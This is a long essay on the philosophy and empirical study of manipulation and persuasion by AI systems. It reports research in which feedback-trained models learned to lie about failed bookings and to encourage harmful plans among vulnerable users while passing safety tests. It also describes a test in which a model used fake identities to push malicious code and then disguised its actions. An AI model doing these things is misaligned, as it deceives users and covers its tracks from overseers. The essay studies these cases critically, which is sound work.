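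The encyclopedia also mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it. This identifies someone who can answer for the harm and correct it. But if two shops' assistants sent buyers the same false deadline, and only one assistant had been carefully tested, it would be strange to say that only the untested one had manipulated anybody. Care seems relevant to how much we should blame each shop, while Klenk's account of injustice better describes what happened to the buyers.

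### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

To prevent manipulation, engineers need something they can measure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose examining a system's incentives, its intent, how covert its influence is and what harm it does.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects, and from those effects to the reward. If the shop trains its assistant to maximise sales, one path runs from the false deadline to a hurried buyer, then to a sale and a reward. The assistant therefore has an incentive to hurry buyers, although it may never learn to do so. An incentive to influence people is not always bad. A program that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what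 pupils believe about maths.

Covertness and harm are hard to measure. People may be wrong about how a system influences them, and asking whether it did may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers have to choose a baseline, such as having no assistant or an honest one.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness, and they insist that designers remain responsible for safety. A definition of manipulation that didn't require intent would cover accidents, such as a false deadline that a system produces once while trying out random messages in training. But there is no agreed way to measure intent.

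### Would the assistant stop if the deadline stopped working?

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none of them was better, given its goals and picture of the world. This is difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody can directly observe its goals or picture of the world. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Researchers can apply this idea from the outside, and Carroll and colleagues suggest using it to measure intent.

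A test of the midnight deadline could go like this, with invented numbers:

1. Researchers run 1,000 conversations with simulated buyers who are ready to pay. The assistant invents a midnight deadline in 300 of them.
2. They repeat the conversations, but each buyer now mentions that she can't pay before her salary arrives on Friday. A deadline tonight can no longer produce a sale. If the assistant still invents one about 300 times, it is probably repeating a phrase from sales scripts. If the number falls to 20, the lie seems to depend on its effect.
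3. As a check, they have the buyers mention something about Friday that doesn't affect payment, such as a birthday. If the deadlines become just as rare, the fall in the previous step had some other cause.
4. They look at what the assistant does instead. If it tells the buyers that the offer ends on Friday at midnight, it has changed the lie in a way that preserves the effect. That is much better evidence of intent than the lie alone.

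The same test would work on Joan. If her relatives enjoyed the presents without guilt and she then stopped giving them, we would have reason to doubt her account of her motives. But a chess program also changes its moves when they stop working, so passing the test doesn't show that a system is conscious or that we can blame it. At most, it shows that the system has the kind of aim Baron and Klenk require.

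The result also depends on what counts as the system. If the shop sends everyone the winning message, the buyer who is waiting for her salary will get it too, so the message fails the test. But if the shop repeated its search with buyers who ignore deadlines, the program would choose different words, so the search process responds to the effect even though the finished product does not.

### How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

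Training a chatbot on its users' ratings is also a search for whatever earns good ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what such training might produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

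Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for a user and got an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users treated the model as a therapist and told it about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement.

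Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users doing so. The descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

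Selective behaviour like this is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. With the same share of vulnerable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The model's scores on safety tests still improved, which could falsely reassure developers. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model switched to a subtler form of manipulation, talking users out of booking instead of falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded.

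These results don't settle whether the model intended to manipulate. When the researchers gave the same user either a gullible or an independent character, the model changed its advice to suit. That resembles the second step of the deadline test, because encouragement would win approval from only one of the two. But the model may just have learned to associate certain descriptions with certain replies. A better test would use a gullible user who makes clear that she will give encouragement a thumbs down. The booking result is also inconclusive, because the new tactic emerged through further training, so the training process may have adapted rather than the model.

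The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This looks like the intention of a paternalistic manipulator, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Real people may reward different things, although the 2% result means that only a few would have to reward harmful replies. Research with real people gives the findings some support. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday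 advice conversations, at least in the short term. Those experiments do not show that ordinary training produces hidden aims.

On the view that careless designers are to blame, these results matter whether or not the model had intentions. A company that now trains a chatbot on users' ratings, without checking how it treats the most suggestible users, can hardly claim the harm was unforeseeable.

### A case with a real target

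In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Scientific American reports that when challenged, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

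The model changed its tactics when the first ones met resistance, which by the behavioural test is far better evidence of intent than a stock phrase about midnight. The institute also thought the model's reasoning was deceptive. According to The Record, it found support for this when a smaller model summarising the reasoning briefly refused to continue, saying it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. But records of a model's reasoning are often inaccurate, so the model's conduct is stronger evidence.

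Anyone who thinks that only agents manipulate must either accept that the model was an agent or call its behaviour merely manipulation-like. The second option seems strained, since a person who did the same things would clearly be manipulating. Klenk's carelessness account counts the behaviour as manipulation if the model had an aim, because fake supporters are no evidence of whether the code is any good. On his injustice account, it was at most attempted manipulation. The maintainer was entitled to honesty about who was asking, but refused the code, so the injustice did not produce the behaviour the model was aiming for.

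Those who hold designers responsible would ask whether Anthropic, which trained the model, and the institute, which ran the test, took enough care to protect outsiders. They can investigate this without first deciding whether the model intended anything.

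## Why is manipulation wrong, and can a good purpose excuse it?

Fake supporters for malicious code are easy to condemn because both the method and the aim are bad. A dishonest method with a kind aim is harder to judge. Suppose a smoker asks a health assistant how likely he is to die within ten years if he keeps smoking. According to its data, the chance is one in ten, but the assistant answers "one in two" because it expects that the true figure won't move him. He gets scared and quits. A year later he learns that the assistant exaggerated and says he is glad it did.

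Most of the theories described so far would count this as manipulation. It is less obvious what was wrong with it, since the smoker is healthier and isn't complaining.

### Always wrong, or wrong unless something outweighs it?

The strictest view is that manipulation is wrong no matter how much good it does. Kant notoriously held this view about lying, but few philosophers hold it about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an FBI interrogator whose prisoner has hidden a bomb in a city. If he can learn where it is only by manipulating her, hardly anyone would say he should let it explode instead.

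On a more moderate view, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, which means wrong to some extent, though other reasons may outweigh the wrong. The interrogator may then manipulate, but he should use an honest method if one would work as well. Others hold that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and that some situations cancel the presumption. A footballer who feints to the left misleads the defender but does not wrong him, because misleading opponents is part of the game. According to the encyclopedia, Marcia Baron combines these views. She holds that the presumption is sometimes cancelled, and that when it isn't, manipulation is still only pro tanto wrong.

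The presumption against manipulation still holds in the smoker's case, because he asked a factual question and expected a true answer. Whether his better health outweighs the wrong depends on what honesty would have achieved. If 20 in every 100 smokers would quit after hearing the true figure and 22 after hearing the false one, the assistant would have to mislead 100 people to gain two more quitters, and 78 would go on smoking with a false belief about their chances. Even the grateful smoker would probably have quit without the lie. The odds of that are ten to one if the 22 include everyone whom the truth would have persuaded.

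If the lie got 60 people to quit instead of 20, it would be much easier to defend. But the assistant would need good evidence of that difference before lying, and one man's gratitude afterwards doesn't provide it.

### Harm and autonomy

Harm to the target may explain why some manipulation is wrong. Swindlers take their victims' savings, and manipulative partners can wear someone down until they tolerate abuse. But harm explains little about the smoker, who benefited from being manipulated. According to the encyclopedia, if harm to the target were the only thing wrong with manipulation, manipulating people for their own benefit could never be wrong to any extent. Most people find that implausible.

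Sunstein (2025) makes a subtler argument from welfare in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objecting that manipulators displace people's choices about their own lives. His reason, quoted in the Living Library's *fifty shades of manipulation*, is that people know what is in their own best interests, so a norm against manipulation is a useful rule of thumb for protecting their welfare. But a rule of thumb can be sound in general and fail in a particular case. If the smoker really is better off, this argument explains why assistants shouldn't make a habit of lying, but not why this lie wronged him.

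Autonomy explains more of why the manipulation was wrong. It was up to the smoker to weigh the pleasure of smoking against the risk, even if he was going to choose badly, and the assistant lied to him about the risk. Some people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death to keep smoking, and he may have been one of them.

Manipulation can also protect a choice that someone has already made. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy could deny that the friend did anything wrong. Or they could say that he reduced her autonomy briefly but increased it overall, which explains why his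 act was both regrettable and justified. The second reply would also cover manipulating a smoker who resolved last week to quit and is now looking for his lighter, but it applies less well to a smoker who never decided to quit.

Sarah Buss, in an influential 2005 article, rejects the connection between manipulation and autonomy. *Much Ado About Truth* (Martin and Strudler, 2012) sets out her argument about deception. People act autonomously when they make the choice that seems justified to them at the time. Deceived people can still do this, so deception leaves their autonomy intact and must be wrong for some other reason. The smoker fits this argument because he saw quitting as justified and he quit. Buss adds that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it and few people would want to live without romance.

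Martin and Strudler dispute the first step with a thought experiment. Scientists have secretly removed your brain and keep it in a vat, but you still seem to wake up each morning and choose pancakes for breakfast. You see the choice as justified, but you have no mouth and there are no pancakes. It would be odd to call this an autonomous choice to eat pancakes, so seeing a choice as justified can't be enough to make it autonomous.

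False beliefs do not always reduce autonomy. Columbus falsely believed that he might reach India by sailing west, but he knew he was gambling. If he had trusted an astrologer over the best evidence, the error would have been his own fault, and the choice would still have been his. Martin and Strudler conclude that a mistake reduces autonomy when it is neither the person's own fault nor part of a reasonable gamble. How the mistake came about also matters. When you trust someone's word, you entrust part of your decision to them, and they compromise your autonomy if they betray that trust. The smoker was not gambling, and he was not at fault for believing a health assistant about health.

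This is a good answer to Buss, but it doesn't explain why deceiving someone who trusts you sometimes seems fine. In another of Martin and Strudler's cases, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, so a friend invents an errand to get him to the airport. Like the smoker, the husband trusted someone who lied to him, and he is glad afterwards. One difference is that the friend lied about something unimportant to the husband and the truth came out within hours, whereas the assistant lied about what the smoker was trying to find out and let him rely on the lie for a year.

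### Using someone's reasoning

Another explanation is that manipulators fail to respect people as people. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The assistant chose "one in two" for its effect on the smoker, and could have chosen "nine in ten" if that had worked better. According to Thomas Hill, the idea that we should reason with others rather than manipulate them by non-rational techniques comes from Kant's duty of respect. But following Kant too closely is risky, according to the encyclopedia, because his idea of a rational agent is so intellectual that respect might come to allow only unemotional argument. The assistant then couldn't even express honest worry.

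Massimo Renzo avoids this problem because he doesn't object to emotion as such. In a 2025 article that the encyclopedia quotes, he argues that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons and make it serve their own ends. In the smoker's case, the plan relied on him to think carefully about a frightening number.

On Renzo's account, the assistant can be accused of using the smoker even though it was pursuing his health. Someone who manipulates you towards your own goal has adopted your happiness as an end, but still doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, the end here being that you succeed. The smoker is glad he quit, but that doesn't show the manipulation was acceptable, because he can be glad and still wish he had been asked.

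### Is there anything special about manipulation?

Sophie Gibert (2023) thinks all these explanations are mistaken to look for something wrong with manipulation as such. According to Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the person, specifically a right against interference. She supports this with cases in which someone makes another person reason worse but seems to do no wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make the sweaters look cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will try something rash. A lawyer calls an expert witness who is a charming family man.

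Gibert can still condemn the health assistant if the smoker has a right to a true answer. But Parmer thinks Gibert appeals to such rights too freely. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert offers no general theory of such rights, and that any such theory would somehow have to forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation.

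Parmer also disputes the evidence. He says that tactics like the taunt and the charming witness are controversial, and that where they are acceptable, the conventions of a competition may explain why. Gibert says that a negotiator who exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity owes him no apology afterwards, which suggests that the manipulation was not wrong in any way. Parmer answers that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is normally wrong and always needs a justification.

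Noggle defines manipulation as influence that induces a mistake, and argues that it is bad because mistakes are bad. Critics doubt that this explains why manipulation feels like a violation, and the smoker's case supports them. His mistake was to believe the false figure "one in two". If he had got that figure by misreading a leaflet, he would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have wronged him.

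In the 2026 article *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen takes the most relaxed view. He argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of it. He also denies that it is bad at its core, arguing that people constantly use it as a "social lubricant", for instance to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation can begin, and that human cooperation would suffer without it.

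For the smoker, the practical difference between these views is small. Cohen can object to the deception, Gibert to the breach of a right and Noggle to the false belief. The views differ more over milder influence. Suppose the assistant learns that a nervous smoker will join a support group only if he feels welcome, so it chats about football until he relaxes and then mentions the group. Cohen would call this manipulation but see no harm in it. Gibert would call it wrong only if it infringed one of the smoker's rights, which seems unlikely. Noggle would probably say it isn't manipulation, because being at ease isn't a mistake.

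Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ between lovers, colleagues and strangers. This view seems especially useful for AI, since the same model can be a poker opponent in one product and a health adviser in another. A bluff that is fair in poker would be a serious breach of trust from a health adviser.

### Captology and the golden rule

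Designers were trying to persuade people for their own good long before chatbots existed. MIT Technology Review (2010) reports that B. J. Fogg coined "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", in 1993, when he was a psychology graduate student at Stanford. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) describes the field as the area where computing and persuasion overlap. Ethics was already one of five perspectives in his 1998 conference paper, *Persuasive Computers*. The publisher's description of his later book, *Persuasive Technology* (Fogg, 2003), includes the question of whether computers can motivate people to stop smoking, buy insurance or join the Army. The benefit to the user is clearer in some of these cases than in others.

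One of Fogg's examples is a pill bottle with a cap that glows and plays music when a dose is due. "The nag gets heavier" as time passes, he told MIT Technology Review, and he said the caps raise the share of patients who comply from 50% to between 80% and 90%. These are Fogg's own figures from an interview, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled trial, and they concern a simple device, not an AI. They also don't show whether patients would keep complying once the cap stopped glowing.

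The caps do show that a method can work when the person knows about it. The patient can see the light, knows what it is for and could throw the cap away. Telling her that the nagging will get heavier doesn't weaken its effect and might even strengthen it. The smoker's assistant could not have been this open about its method. If it had said, "I am telling you one in two because it will frighten you, and the real figure is one in ten," the number would have lost its effect.

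An AI can also be open and still be effective, as the experiment with conspiracy theorists and Kalla's open conversations about politics showed. Neither experiment measured how many smokers an honest assistant could get to quit. To find out, researchers could randomly assign smokers to an assistant that explains its methods or to one that uses the same methods without explaining them, then check who is still not smoking a year later.

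The best-known early work on the ethics of persuasive products is Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999). They imagine financial software that persuades people to invest in the stock market shortly before a crash, then ask whether it would matter morally if its makers had agreed with certain companies to promote their shares. Their principles come mostly from rule-based utilitarianism, though they may look like absolute prohibitions. This approach adopts a rule only if following it every time does more good than making exceptions. A rule against exaggerating health risks could therefore be right even if breaking it would have helped a particular smoker.

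Their golden rule is that designers should not persuade others to do anything they themselves would not want to be persuaded to do. The rule is easy to remember and rules out the crude cases. For example, a designer who would hate to be talked into buying shares that someone had paid to promote should not build software that does this to others.

The rule works badly when designers have unusual tastes. It would allow a designer who loves being bullied out of bed for a run at five in the morning to bully everyone else the same way. A wealthy designer who would never want a 120-euro laptop warranty would have to stop the shop's assistant from recommending it, even to a buyer who could not afford a repair. The rule also concerns what people are persuaded to do more than how they are persuaded. A designer who smokes and longs to quit would want someone to persuade him, so the rule permits the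 assistant's lie about the ten-year risk.

One way to fix this is for designers to ask what they would want if they had the user's values and circumstances, and to ask this about the method as well as the aim. This rule is better, but designers can't follow it by relying on their own feelings. They have to find out what users want, and the simplest way is often to ask them.

### Nudges and paternalism

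Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, hoped to help people choose better without taking choices away. If a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level and the cake lower down, anyone who wants cake can still have it.

Few people object much to nudges that make information easier to understand, though even these involve a choice about what to emphasize. According to the encyclopedia, nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for its effect on their health rather than its taste. People mainly dispute nudges that depend on habits we don't notice, such as reaching for whatever is at eye level. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these mechanisms are manipulative. Some, including Sunstein, argue that a nudge can be justified even if it is manipulative. Others worry more about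 who does the nudging, since a government that steers its citizens has to decide what is good for them.

Sarah Skwire gives critics of paternalism another argument. She objects that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call many sales practices manipulative because they find the resulting choices too irrational to be free. On her view, talk of manipulation can itself become an excuse for overruling people, particularly those outside the elite. The same could happen with a health assistant. Some people smoke knowing the risks, but its developers might conclude that anyone who goes on smoking must be under the influence of tobacco advertising, and that correcting this by any means would set them free.

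The assistant's lie goes well beyond a nudge. A nudge would put "choose a date to stop" at the top of the smoker's screen and "not now" below it. He might pick the first option because it comes first, but he would still know he had a one-in-ten chance of dying, and he could freely change his mind the next day. That makes the nudge much easier to defend, though it still steers him towards a goal that somebody has chosen.

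### Who chose the goal?

Sometimes the user has chosen the purpose and asked for pressure to help him achieve it. Suppose a smoker tells an AI assistant in January that he wants to quit by June and asks it to be hard on him when he wavers. The assistant may then remind him of his reasons, refuse to help him find an open tobacconist and ask every evening how the day went, all of which might be intrusive if he hadn't asked for it. His request doesn't permit lying, just as hiring a strict fitness coach doesn't permit the coach to invent medical results. He could extend it by saying, "Frighten me, and never mind whether it's true." That would come close to cancelling the presumption against manipulation, as the rules of a game do, but it would also give him good reason to disbelieve whatever the assistant said next.

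The case is harder if he says in April that he has changed his mind. If the assistant treats this as weakness, it may hold him to a goal he no longer has, but if it gives up at once, it fails him on the kind of evening he worried about in January. People can settle some of this in advance, for instance by agreeing that the assistant will argue with them once, wait a day and then accept their answer. The woman who left her abusive partner could have made a similar arrangement with her friend, who could then have helped her openly.

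When the AI infers a goal, the user hasn't agreed to it. A smoker who mentions a cough and a new grandchild may well want to stop smoking. But even if the assistant is right about this nine times out of ten, across a million such users it would press 100,000 people towards something they don't want. It can simply ask, "Would you like help to stop?" An assistant that avoids asking because the user might say no shows that it is prepared to pursue the goal whether or not the user shares it.

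An operator's goal calls for more suspicion, even when it matches the user's. Suppose a health insurer runs the assistant because smokers cost it money. The insurer and the smoker both gain if he quits, and there is nothing wrong with that. But the insurer might also save money if he put off an expensive lung scan, and an assistant instructed to cut costs could use his trust to discourage the scan. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's financial software has the same fault, because a customer can't tell whether it recommends a share for his sake or the company's. The insurer should therefore tell the smoker what it stands to gain and let him set the goal himself. If he then asks for help quitting, the assistant can give it, starting with the figure of one in ten.

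## Is argument always legitimate, however persuasive the AI?

An assistant that gives a smoker a true figure about smoking and argues openly from it is using rational persuasion, which is legitimate under nearly every theory of manipulation. But some speakers argue far better than their listeners. Socrates worried about orators who could out-argue a doctor in front of an ignorant audience. Language models can now out-argue trained debaters in text conversations, so the same worry applies even when a model uses only arguments.

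### Champion debaters and charity canvassers

Early experiments suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. Four of the seven had the model write a single message instead of holding a conversation, and most used models no newer than GPT-4.

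The UK AI Security Institute has since tested newer models against much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, typically about 14 minutes long. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader, without saying which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

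| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had every advantage the researchers could think of. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching improved their results by only about a point, which could have been chance.

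The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54.

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

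Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

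### Facts persuade, even when they are wrong

The AI seems to have won by giving people a lot of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims changed opinions more. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

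Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when told to use facts than when told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But they were less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%.

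The falsehoods may be a by-product of a model having to keep producing facts for one side and running out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better.

Making a model highly persuasive also takes fairly few resources. The researchers had a small, freely available model generate at least 12 candidates for each reply, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

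Elections are a harder test because many voters already have strong opinions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. They became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

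### One model, both sides

These experiments mostly concern questions on which reasonable people differ. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth gives an AI an advantage, using conspiracy theories, which are mostly false. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

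In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar effects. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false, yet on average the model was not measurably more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

Large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. After another conversation rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

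In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. The increase was smaller partly because GPT-4o failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. In the other conversations it was still somewhat persuasive, largely because it chose true facts that suggested a false conclusion, as in the example of the warranty at 33 cents a day.

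Newer models differed sharply when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied only about a fifth of the time, and when it was supposed to argue in favour, belief fell by 14 points. Although the other three models did not resist much, a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists arguing for falsehoods.

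### Why the world may be harder to persuade than a volunteer

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the media researcher Felix Simon accepts these results but doubts that they will lead to large effects on society. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a political campaign has to get their attention first. Language models would still save campaigns money, but only a moderate amount. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs 48 to 75 dollars with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with 100 dollars by traditional methods.

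Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* adds that people persuaded by a model will probably hear the other side too, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original view is likely to influence them again. The decay in the September follow-up and the tiny effect of Kalla's stealthy chatbot both fit this.

How far an AI shifts public opinion depends on how many people give it their attention. As a rough calculation, if a tenth of the electorate each had one conversation with a lasting effect of 1.9 points, and nobody else was affected, average opinion would move by 0.19 points. Repeated conversations might add up to more, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

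This is a good argument against panic about elections, but it is less reassuring about shops, insurers and scammers. A customer who opens a chat window is already giving the assistant her attention, and a seller needs to persuade her only once. The donations were small, but people had still given away real money, even though they felt no more generous months later. Whether an influence is legitimate also doesn't depend on how many people it reaches.

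### Why a better argument should be allowed to win

The usual defence of argument is that it leaves the decision to the listener. If an AI gives a buyer true and relevant facts about a warranty, she can think about them, ask questions or ignore them. The AI does not seem to wrong her, however well it explains those facts.

This defence also has a public version, based on the democratic ideal that people should yield to the "unforced force of the better argument", which Argyle refers to in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. On this view, a rule that shielded people from a machine's better argument would help keep their mistaken beliefs in place. The experiments give this view some support, since the models relied more on evidence than on emotional tricks. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, misinformation specialist Ethan Porter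 says the results show that people do not reject facts merely because they conflict with their beliefs.

But in the same article the philosopher Adina Roskies points out that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are accurate. The ideal assumes that the side with the better argument is usually right. If a speaker can make either side look better, the listener's freedom to judge is worth much less, because her judgement no longer depends much on which side is right.

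### How much should being convinced count for?

A simple calculation makes this objection precise. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She then hears a case for it and finds the case convincing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new probability:

P(true, given that she is convinced) = 0.5*t* / (0.5*t* + 0.5*f*)

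Here *t* is the share of true claims for which the speaker can make a case that convinces her, and *f* is the corresponding share of false claims.

If a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, how much a convincing case should raise her belief depends on how often the speaker can make one for false claims. An ordinary speaker who can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones should raise it to 75% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). A brilliant speaker who can do so for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones should raise it only to 51% (0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45)). The brilliant speaker is better at arguing for true claims, but should hardly change her belief because he can argue for false ones almost as well.

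She learns more if the brilliant speaker fails to make a convincing case, which should lower her belief to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%.

The argument assumes that the speaker chooses a side without regard to the truth, as an AI does when an operator tells it what to promote. It also assumes that the listener has a rough idea of the speaker's success rates, which few people know for a chatbot. Finally, it assumes that she starts at 50%, although this matters less, since someone who starts at 90% should still rise only to about 90.5% after hearing the brilliant speaker.

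The Bayesian argument's most questionable assumption is that she has only her feeling of being convinced to go on. A proof she can check line by line is just as good from a liar as from an honest person. The same is true of the warranty sum, which needs only three numbers and a multiplication. The Bayesian argument therefore applies only to arguments she can't check and has to judge by their overall impression, which include most arguments about economic policy or the safety of a drug.

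The conspiracy experiments suggest that current models fall somewhere between the two speakers. If we treat all the theories as false and count people as convinced only if they moved at least 40 points, the model in the first experiment convinced 16% of people when it argued for the truth and 7% when it argued for a falsehood. Someone who started at 50% and was convinced should therefore end up with a confidence of 16 / (16 + 7), or about 70%, in the model's claim. Smaller changes of mind deserve less trust, because the average shift was about as large in either direction.

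### Making conviction mean something again

All of this can change if something, such as a commitment to accuracy, makes false claims harder to argue for. If the brilliant speaker agrees to argue for only one in five false claims, as GPT-5.2 roughly did with the conspiracy theories, *f* falls from 90% to 18%. Being convinced should then raise the listener's belief to 84%. She still needs a reason to think that the commitment is real, because a dishonest operator would promise the same thing. Even a real commitment won't stop a model from arguing for a false claim that it mistakes for a true one.

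Independent checking can have a similar effect. If a fact-checker approves every good case for a true claim and only a third of the convincing cases for false ones, a listener convinced by an approved case should be 76% confident that the claim is true. The checker doesn't have to be very good, but it has to make different mistakes from the speaker. A second chatbot trained on much the same text might share the first one's errors.

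A third remedy is to give the AI an opponent. Suppose two brilliant AIs argue opposite sides, and each convinces her at the same rates as before, independently of the other. About 86% of the time she will find both cases convincing and be back at 50%. When only one convinces her, it will be the true one 68% of the time. So hearing a polished speech from each side will rarely settle the question. A debate should work better if each side can attack the other's claims, because a rebuttal may expose false claims that she would otherwise accept. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments suggest this, though the participants also learned that the first AI had misled them.

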